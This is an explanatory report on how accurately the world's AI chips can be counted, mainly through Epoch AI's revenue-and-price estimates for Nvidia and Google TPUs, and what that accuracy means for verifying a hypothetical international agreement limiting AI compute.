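# How accurately the world's AI chips can be counted, and how much computing power a state could hide

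## What is being counted, and why an agreement would need the count

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100. Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and chips from Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Beijing firm Cambricon. The companies behind the largest AI models buy or rent these chips by the hundred thousand, but no public body counts how many exist. Analysts estimate the total, mostly from chip companies' revenue and chip prices.

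The number of AI chips would become a security question if governments agreed to limit large-scale AI training. Under such an agreement, each state would declare its chips, and the other parties could send inspectors or install instruments to check what those chips do. But a state could accurately describe every chip it declares and still leave out a warehouse full of others. To be confident that no large stock is undeclared, the other parties need a rough estimate of how many chips the state could have, based on sources other than the state itself.

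As of late November 2026, no agreement limiting AI chips appears to be in force. In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of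 military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The existing chip restrictions are American export controls, which govern what Chinese customers may buy or rent but don't require any state to declare the chips it already has. The agreement that would need a count is therefore hypothetical, and its outline comes from researchers' proposals.

### Undeclared use and undeclared chips

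*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describes what a verifier would have to establish. Organisations in each state would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then check that the declared uses took place as described and kept to the rules, and that no large-scale use went undeclared. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

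A state can break the second condition by running a forbidden job either on a declared cluster or on undeclared chips, which might be in an unlisted part of a known data centre or at a separate site. Evidence that would expose one of these violations does little to expose the other. Power meters or network taps at a known cluster could reveal that its chips did more work than the declared jobs require, but they provide no information about a building the inspectors don't know exists.

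Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. By this reasoning, better monitoring of declared data centres would make undeclared ones more attractive. A state could also combine some unexplained hours on declared machines with a modest number of undeclared chips, and stay under the threshold for each. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting each threshold at half the level that would otherwise cause concern. They base the scheme on chips because the other inputs to AI are harder to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

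To find undeclared chips, a verifier can search for the data centres that hold them or track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips. They expect developers to become able to spread one training run across distant sites, so 100,000 H100s could be split among twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and a 2023 estimate already put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at around 500. Many data centres do no AI work, and some are too sensitive for a government to open to foreigners. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, where inspectors could begin to track each one.

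The strength of this argument depends on the size of the penalty for splitting up a training run. Scher and Thiergart use 30% as an illustration, not a measurement, and judge that a state intent on cheating would accept it. They also allow that a search for sites might work if only data centres with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Still, Baker and colleagues rank the methods in much the same way. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements that a determined state could get around, and they place a verified chain of custody for chips among the main methods.

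Tracking chips from the factory works only for chips not yet made. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions already sold, only of public estimates, which they describe as often very uncertain. Chips designed to refuse forbidden work would not remove this difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters whose chips lack the feature. Any agreement signed in the next few years would therefore begin with a large stock of untracked chips and an estimate of its size.

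### The accounting identity

The role of that estimate is easiest to see as a subtraction:

**chips made − chips retired − chips declared and located = chips unaccounted for**

For a single state, "chips made" means every chip the state has manufactured, bought or smuggled in, minus those it has passed on to others. "Declared and located" chips are those the state has reported and a verifier has confirmed are at the reported location. Retirement also needs proof, because a state could hide 50,000 chips by reporting them as scrapped. The chain of custody that Baker and colleagues describe therefore continues until a chip is destroyed.

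Besides any hidden chips, the remainder includes chips in transit or in storage, chips in clusters too small for anyone to declare, chips that an owner threw away without a record, and every error in the other three terms, so it is not a count of hidden chips. Nuclear inspectors work with a similar remainder, which they call material unaccounted for, but they start from measured quantities of material, while a chip inspector would start from an estimate.

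### The H100-equivalent

The subtraction needs a common unit, because a million chips of one kind may do several times the work of a million of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database of a research organisation that tracks AI development, calculates as follows:

**H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)**

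The operations counted are dense 8-bit operations. "8-bit" refers to a compact number format that developers now widely use to run models and that the major laboratories also use to train them. "Dense" means that the figure excludes the higher speeds chipmakers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Google's TPU v7 performs these operations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 runs at about 26% of the H100's speed, so a million of them count as 260,000 H100e.

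These ratios come from specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. The specifications can also be uncertain. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites published 16-bit figures from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. An inspector who counted every 910B in China without knowing which variants they were would know their combined capacity only to within a factor of about 1.4.

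Anyone counting AI chips must also decide which chips qualify. The database covers the six designers named at the start of this section. It leaves out the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, Intel's accelerators and those of several start-ups. Epoch AI believes these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, a judgement based partly on what it calls tacit knowledge. The database also excludes gaming processors. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which depends on a chip's performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. If negotiators and analysts used different definitions, chips covered by only one of them would appear in the remainder even though nobody had hidden them.

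### Shipments, stock and operating capacity

Shipments are the chips that makers deliver in a given period. The stock is all the chips sold to date that still work, and operating capacity is the part of the stock that is installed and switched on. An agreement would have to cover the stock, because a chip in storage draws no power today but can be put into a server next month.

Published figures do not always separate the three clearly. Epoch AI aims to count chips when they are delivered, ready for installation, but its evidence differs by maker. For Google's TPUs, it estimates how many Broadcom, Google's design partner, has manufactured. For Amazon, it relies on a February 2026 company statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

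Epoch AI estimates the stock of chips by adding up deliveries, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, without subtracting retired chips. It argues that sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wears out. Ignoring retirement seems reasonable while that growth lasts, but it would become less so if sales levelled off, because Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years.

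The third term is the least complete in public data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covered 86 sites in September 2026 and an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Most of the other 56% is probably in ordinary commercial facilities that nobody has mapped yet, and that percentage depends on an estimate of the global total. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so a list of owners and a list of users would include many of the same chips.

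### Who publishes the counts, and how wide the errors are

Epoch AI publishes what it believes is the most complete public data on AI chip sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e, and Epoch AI's methodology page now puts it at about 20 million. Research firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia, and banks such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, publish figures for particular chipmakers. Epoch AI uses many of these figures as inputs or checks, so agreement between its numbers and theirs is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

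None of the estimators knows the inputs exactly. A simple example is the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Analysts quoted by Reuters put its 2024 revenue at over $12 billion, and Epoch AI assumes a price between $10,000 and $15,000. If the revenue was exactly $12 billion, Nvidia sold 1.2 million chips at the lower price or 800,000 at the higher.

Most estimates have several uncertain inputs, such as the share of a company's revenue that comes from AI chips, the mix of chip models and the price of each, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the central estimate. As Epoch AI explains, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

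The simulation is useful when errors combine. Suppose that the number of chips is the product of two inputs, each with a 90% interval whose top is 1.5 times its bottom. Multiplying the two bottoms and the two tops would give a range that spans a factor of 2.25. But independent errors are rarely both extreme in the same direction. If the inputs have bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, which Epoch AI uses for prices, the 90% interval for the product spans a factor of about 1.8. If the errors have a common cause, such as one analyst supplying both figures, the true spread is wider than a simulation with independent draws would give.

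In most of Epoch AI's intervals, the upper end is roughly twice the lower end. The intervals cover only the uncertainties that the modeller thought to include, and one estimate has already proved much too high. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon, according to its *Changelog*.

An interval that wide makes it hard to calculate how many chips are unaccounted for. Suppose analysts estimate that a state has acquired 1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 700,000 to 1.4 million. The state has retired 50,000 and declared 900,000, and inspectors have found every declared chip. The central estimate leaves 50,000 unaccounted for, but the interval on that remainder runs from minus 250,000 to 450,000. A negative remainder would mean that the analysts' figure for acquisitions was too low. On this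 evidence, the other parties could not tell whether the state had declared everything or hidden 300,000.

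## Inferring Nvidia's shipments from its revenue

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a world count can't be much more accurate than the Nvidia count inside it. Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units). The A100 was its leading AI chip until late 2022. The Hopper generation (the H100 and later the H200) came next, followed by Blackwell (the B200 and B300) from late 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Nvidia also designed the A800, the H800 and later the H20 for China to comply with American export controls.

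Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but doesn't regularly publish how many chips it ships, so Epoch AI estimates shipments by dividing revenue by price, as in the earlier H20 example. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia estimates more than those for any other chipmaker because Nvidia reports the relevant revenue directly, the press and analysts cover the company closely, and its chief executive once disclosed shipment totals that outsiders can compare with the estimates.

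### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data centre compute revenue and excludes networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Nvidia has traditionally divided its data centre sales into these two categories, and compute has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 covers roughly February 2024 to January 2025.

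Some of this money didn't pay for hardware. Nvidia's compute revenue includes AI software and a cloud rental service, which together brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue. Removing the cloud income should leave out few chips, because Nvidia runs the service mostly on hardware that it rents back from companies it sold it to, and those sales are already counted.

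Epoch AI then divides the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no consistent breakdown, but its executives often tell investors how a new product is selling. Epoch AI knows from these remarks that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. For the Chinese versions, it relies mainly on China's share of sales, which was about 19% while the A800 and H800 were legal and about 13% in the H20's main year. It assigns no revenue to the L40, a lower-grade data centre GPU with little public sales data, and so in effect counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue.

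The last step is to divide each model's revenue by its average price:

**units = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price**

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors carry through in proportion. If the model's share is 5% too high, the count is 5% too high, and if the price is 5% too high, the count is about 5% too low. For small errors:

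**% error in units ≈ % error in revenue + % error in hardware share + % error in model's share − % error in price**

Reported revenue adds almost no error, and the hardware share adds about 2% in either direction. The error from a chip model's share is larger for chips that Nvidia sold less of. Assigning $2 billion of revenue to the wrong generation in fiscal 2025 would change the Hopper count by less than 3% but the Blackwell count by 18%, because Blackwell had just gone on sale.

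### Fiscal 2025 as a worked example

The arithmetic below applies Epoch AI's inputs to fiscal 2025, using single values in place of its ranges.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | $102.3 billion |
| Remove 3% for software and cloud | $99.2 billion |
| Remove 13% of what is left for H20s | $86.3 billion |
| Remove $11 billion for Blackwell | $75.3 billion |
| Divide by $28,200 per chip | 2.7 million H100s and H200s |

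The $28,200 price is the geometric mean of Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000. The lower price gives 3.0 million chips and the higher one 2.35 million. Epoch AI's quarterly medians for calendar 2024 add up to 2.67 million, almost exactly the result in the table. Because both calculations use the same inputs, this agreement confirms only that the table's shorter calculation reproduces Epoch AI's full simulation.

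Price accounts for most of the uncertainty. The range extends 11–13% either side of its centre. By comparison, if H20s had taken 15% of hardware revenue instead of 13%, Nvidia would have sold about 70,000 fewer H100s and H200s, a change of less than 3%. If the errors are independent and are about 12.5% for price, 3% for the allocation among models and 2% for software, they combine to 13%, the square root of the sum of their squares. Eliminating the two smaller errors would only reduce the total to about 12.5%, while halving the price error would reduce it to about 7%.

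### Why the price is uncertain

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its leading AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price may have been an A100 server in 2020, at $199,000 for eight GPUs. For later products, Epoch AI collects price figures from journalists and analysts.

Published estimates of the H100's price run from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the chip and others include the server. In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about $24,000 for each GPU alone and $34,000 per GPU for a complete eight-GPU server. An analyst who mistook that server price per GPU for the chip price would undercount the chips by almost 30%. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000, but didn't specify whether this included a server. In September 2024, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis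 as saying that Nvidia had recently cut its prices and was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000.

The correct divisor lies between the two, because Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and others inside complete servers. When it sells a server, its compute revenue also includes the payment for the casing, processors and other parts. By one breakdown, a complete H100 server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs. But a 2023 article estimated that servers assembled by Nvidia brought in only about 20% of its data centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling most of the rest. If both figures are right, the other server parts made up about 5.5% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price range to allow for this premium rather than modelling it separately.

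The H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, compared with 80 in the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory costs about $1,000 and would add about $4,000 to the price at Nvidia's usual profit margin. Nvidia has never disclosed how many Hopper chips were H200s, although at least one analyst expected them to be the majority from the second half of 2024. If half of a year's Hopper chips were H200s, the average price would be about $2,000 higher than for H100s alone, and the estimated number of chips would be about 7% lower. The two chips have similar computing speeds, so counting them together affects the total in H100e only through the price.

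Discounts are even harder to observe. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, negotiate private contracts, while the prices that reach the press may come from smaller buyers. In the small set of public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers were paying less than $24,000 per GPU for the same kind of server. An average price should weight each customer by the number of chips it buys, but outsiders can't calculate that from public data.

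Blackwell price estimates come mostly from the price of the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. For a rack with B200s, SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. HSBC estimated $3 million for a B300 rack, but Apple, which isn't a hyperscale buyer of AI chips, reportedly paid $3.7–4 million. Nvidia records a rack's networking equipment as networking revenue, so Epoch AI adjusts these figures downwards. It uses $33,000–42,000 for the B200, a range whose width it calls "somewhat unprincipled", and $38,000–49,000 for the B300.

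Epoch AI also estimated the B200's price from its production cost, which it puts at about $6,400. If Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is 75–80%, the price would be between about $25,000 and $32,000. This is entirely below the range that Epoch AI adopted. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because Nvidia publishes a margin for the whole company and not for the B200. A lower price would mean that Nvidia sold more chips for the same revenue.

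### Huang's disclosure and the two dies

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. According to small print on his slide, the Blackwell figure counts each die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, as a GPU. A Blackwell GPU contains two dies in a single package, so the figure amounts to 3 million GPUs.

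A reader who missed the note would have doubled the Blackwell count. Each package is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the mistake would add about 7.6 million H100e, far more than any plausible error in the price would. Usage of "GPU" is still inconsistent. Under Huang's convention, an NVL72 rack holds 144 GPUs, although Nvidia named it for its 72 packages. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes its unit as "GPU dies" but counts packages, at 72 per rack.

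The table below compares Huang's figures with Epoch AI's estimates, both counted in packages. The H100e row is calculated from the two counts, at about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell GPU.

| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
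| All chips, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The totals for all chips are close because the two errors partly cancel. They cancel less when measured in H100e, since each missing Blackwell GPU counts for more than two and a half surplus Hoppers. An analyst who assigned revenue to the wrong generation could therefore get the number of chips nearly right and still misjudge the computing power. At Epoch AI's average prices, $1 billion buys about 35,000 H100e as 2024 Hoppers but about 68,000 as B200s.

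### How much the comparison proves

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions when it already knew Nvidia's figure. As The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports, Epoch AI first published the data on 8 January 2026, when Huang's figures were already public. Three weeks later, Epoch AI reported that a bug in its Nvidia code had made it use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count almost unchanged.

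The adjustment may well have improved the estimate, since an analyst who learns the true number of chips sold should use it to correct an uncertain price. But the same number can't then serve as an independent test of that price. Epoch AI notes beside its 2024 and 2025 Hopper price ranges that it raised them partly because of Huang's disclosure. Without the adjustment, the estimate might have been well above 4 million. At $22,000 per chip, which is within the range SemiAnalysis gave for late 2024, the worked example for fiscal 2025 would yield 3.4 million Hoppers in that year alone.

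In the same statement, Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. This fits the model less well, because Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. Epoch AI therefore settled on an average price closer to $30,000, which keeps the count near Huang's but leaves the revenue and price above his.

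Some of the extra $26 billion may come from rounding or from sales of server parts, software, L40s, A100s or Blackwell chips. Epoch AI doubts that L40s could explain close to $20 billion, since one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. If the $126 billion includes revenue from products other than Hoppers, the higher "price" partly corrects for that. This doesn't make the Hopper total less accurate, but the same correction might not suit a later generation with a different mix of products.

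Blackwell provides a better test because Epoch AI's changelog mentions no similar adjustment to Blackwell prices. The estimate is 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million, a larger gap than the published uncertainty allows. Epoch AI gives a 95th percentile for each Blackwell model in each quarter, and these add up to 2.97 million. Even that sum assumes that the estimates are far too low in every quarter at once. If the quarterly errors were independent, the upper end for the total would be lower. Huang may have rounded up slightly, but Epoch AI thinks the head of a listed company would more probably round down.

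Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. That can explain only part of the gap. Moving about $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would reduce the Hopper count to 4 million, but at Epoch AI's prices it would raise the Blackwell count only to about 2.76 million. Moving more would make the Hopper count too low. Closing the rest of the gap would require an average Blackwell price about 8% below the one in the model. If the allocation is correct and only the price is wrong, the average Blackwell price must have been about $33,000, which is at the bottom of the B200 range and not far above the estimate from production cost.

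A lower average price could mean that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper variants. Epoch AI uses prices for the versions that go into NVL72 racks, while standalone B200s cost a little less and the weaker B100 costs even less. If B100s made up much of the total, the model would undercount chips, but the missing computing power would be smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI considers B100s a low-volume product. It leaves the discrepancy unresolved because it considers the results close enough and aims to model all of Nvidia's sales.

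A total error of 2% in chips, or 7% in H100e, is small for an estimate built from press reports of prices. But both figures come from a single date, and the estimate for one of the two chip generations had already been fitted to the figure it was checked against. The 15% error for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how accurate the method is for a recent chip before Nvidia reveals how many it has sold.

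### Rubin and the year after the disclosure

In late 2026, Epoch AI's quarterly Nvidia series still ended in October 2025 and contained no figures for Rubin. It therefore leaves out a large part of the stock, because Nvidia's sales have grown so much since then. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $334 billion from November 2025 to October 2026, compared with $309 billion from February 2022 to October 2025. More than half of its data centre revenue since February 2022 therefore came after the last date on which anyone could compare the model with a total from Nvidia.

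The method still works for the first half of that year. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives compute revenue of $51.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026, and Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion for the following quarter. Deducting 3% for software leaves $108 billion. If all of that had come from B300s sold at the prices Epoch AI uses, Nvidia would have shipped between 2.2 and 2.85 million of them in six months, which is about the model's total for all Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Nvidia also sold other chips and its prices may have changed.

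For later quarters, even the starting figure is less certain. In May 2026, Nvidia began to divide data centre revenue between hyperscalers and a second group of smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises. Its revenue tables restate earlier quarters in the same way. The May announcement still included compute and networking figures under the old system, but in August Nvidia (2026) announced data centre revenue of $89.0 billion without them. For the quarter to October, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) breaks down by customer group.

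An analyst who can't find the compute figure in Nvidia's longer filings would have to estimate it. Networking rose from 18% of data centre revenue in the quarter to January to 20% in the quarter to April. If networking's share in the October quarter was between 18% and 25%, compute revenue was between $81 billion and $88 billion. This range adds an error of about 4% in either direction to a step that previously had almost none.

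Dividing revenue among products has also become harder. Nvidia now sells its Vera central processors separately as well as inside Rubin systems, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects its total revenue from central processors to more than double in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has also begun full production of the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running AI models that isn't a GPU. A model that treats all hardware revenue as GPU revenue would therefore overcount GPUs. Forecasts of the product mix can help. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) predicted in April that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs that year. This is a share of units, so using it to divide revenue requires the products' relative prices.

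Nvidia also still sells Hopper chips. It shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data centre products to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At Epoch AI's 2025 Hopper prices, that would be about 80,000 to 110,000 chips, although Chinese customers may have paid a different price. Huang's 2025 totals can't be used to check such sales because they excluded China.

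Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the same quarter, its first of production shipments. Nvidia didn't disclose how many chips it shipped, and Epoch AI has published no price range for estimating the number from revenue. The revenue would represent almost 400,000 GPUs at $50,000 each or almost 250,000 at $80,000 each, though these prices are only illustrative. Some of the $20 billion may also have come from networking, since Observer describes Rubin as a system that combines processors with the networking that connects them. That portion should be subtracted before dividing by the price per GPU.

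Knowing Rubin's production cost wouldn't be enough to determine its price, because Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027 as Rubin shipments grow. At a margin of 75%, a chip sells for four times its production cost, but at 71.5% it sells for about 3.5 times. Applying the old margin to Rubin would make the estimated price about 14% too high and the estimated chip count about 12% too low, even if the cost estimate were perfect. The published margin also covers the whole company, so Rubin's own margin could be even lower.

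Another count from Nvidia like Huang's would help more than any refinement of these assumptions. The closest disclosure in the second half of 2026 covers future deliveries to one customer. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs between the second half of 2026 and mid-2028. If Nvidia was counting dies, as Huang did in 2025, and the order consists of Blackwell and Rubin chips, the order is for 1 million packages.

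## Estimating Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese chips

Dividing revenue by price works for Nvidia because Nvidia sells its chips to other companies and reports the income. Google and Amazon have built chips mainly for their own data centres, where they use them or rent out time on them, so their accounts show no chip sales. AMD does sell its AI chips but combines the income with that from its other processors. Huawei doesn't regularly disclose how many it sells, while the much smaller Cambricon gives unit counts in its annual report. Epoch AI therefore uses a different method for each company, and some are much weaker than others.

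### Google

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. As Epoch AI explains, this makes it possible to start from Broadcom's revenue:

**TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of that ÷ average price**

Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. This includes networking chips, but Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65–70% of it, which would be $8–8.5 billion. The main customers for these that year were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which it disclosed only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

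For fiscal 2025, Epoch AI estimated Google's share in other ways. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion, of which about $13 billion came from custom accelerators. If Google's spending on TPUs grew as fast as its total capital spending, that spending reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion. An estimate of $12 billion is therefore probably within about 10% of the truth, unless the analysts have all misread the same remarks by Broadcom.

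The price is harder to estimate. Neither company publishes it, so Epoch AI works out what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The cost of the processor die depends on TSMC's price per wafer, the size of the die and the proportion of dies that work. Epoch AI then adds the memory, the packaging that joins it to the die, and the power hardware, circuit board, assembly and testing. For the v7, which Google released in late 2025, the total comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. The price follows from the margin:

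**price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)**

Epoch AI assumes a margin of about 60%, with a range from 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to produce would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin. The margin creates more uncertainty than the production cost does. The evidence for it is mostly remarks to investors. Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said that they earned less than the company average, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45–50%.

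These assumptions give a median price of $12,000 for the v7. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the same figure, and one analyst estimated $13,000. But a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and its estimates for three earlier TPUs were close to Epoch AI's. At $8,000 per chip, the same revenue would pay for 50% more chips than at $12,000.

### Why the mix of TPU generations matters

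Google produces several TPU models at once, and they differ far more in computing power than in price. The v5e and v6e are cheaper chips optimised for running AI models, while the v5p and v7 have more memory and suit training. The table below shows what $1 billion would buy of each chip, based on Epoch AI's prices and speeds.

| TPU | Median price | H100e per chip | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
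|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

An analyst who assigns $1 billion to the v6e instead of the v5e reduces the estimated number of chips by a third and triples the estimated computing power. The date when production moved from the v5e to the v6e is therefore one of the most important inputs in the model, and Google hasn't published it.

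Epoch AI changed its estimate of that date on 29 January 2026, three weeks after it first released the data. Following feedback from experts, it revised the model so that new TPU generations replaced old ones faster. In the revised version, v5e production ends by the end of 2024 and the v6e is dominant by the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also increased the v5p's share of 2024 production and assumed a lower margin for Broadcom.

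The revision raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, because the average TPU in the model became about 29% more powerful. Estimated spending rose by less than 3%. Moving revenue from the v5e to the v6e would by itself have reduced the chip count, but the lower margins made each TPU cheaper, which raised the count again.

The TPU estimates in the table Epoch AI published with these changes add up to about 5.7 million chips and 3.1 million H100e from late 2022 to early November 2025, so the revision must have added roughly 800,000 H100e but fewer than 300,000 chips. If the revised estimates are right, an inspector who had counted every TPU in the world would have found the first version's chip total nearly correct but its computing power much too low.

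The second version may not be accurate. Epoch AI's estimates of the mix rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, and there is no disclosure like Jensen Huang's to check them against. The experts say that each production line makes one model at a time and switches quickly to the next, with separate lines for the cheaper and the training-focused models. Relative to the number of chips, the uncertainty is greatest when a model is entering or leaving production. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the v7's first quarter runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips, a factor of more than three. For the v5p's last quarter, it runs from 9,000 to 53,000, a factor of about six.

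The mix of TPU versions can change quickly. In the same table, Epoch AI estimates that Google received 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.4 million in 2025 up to early November, an increase of less than 10%. Their combined computing power tripled from about 730,000 to 2.2 million H100e, mostly because the v6e had replaced the v5e.

### TPUs in 2026

This pattern continued in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips was almost the same as a year earlier, but their computing power was about 2.5 times as high. From the previous quarter, the number of chips rose by about 65% and their computing power doubled.

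The average for the quarter was about 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7 provides. Rounding or a newer model could explain the difference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU v8i in its fiscal third quarter, which ended around the start of August. As with the transition from the v5e to the v6e, an analyst has to decide how much of each quarter's revenue belongs to the new chip.

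It has also become harder to isolate Google's share of Broadcom's revenue. In 2024 Broadcom had one other large customer, whose spending was public. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said that shipments were growing for Google's TPUs, for TPUs that go to Anthropic, and for custom chips that OpenAI and Meta designed. A count of TPUs has to exclude the OpenAI and Meta chips but include Anthropic's TPUs, for which SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* put demand at 1 million or more.

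Broadcom's AI chip revenue for that quarter was $16.7 billion, as TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028* reports, compared with $20 billion in the whole of fiscal 2025. If custom accelerators still made up 65% of that revenue, they brought in about $10.9 billion. Attributing a tenth of this to the wrong customer would change that quarter's TPU count by about 90,000 v7s, or 210,000 H100e.

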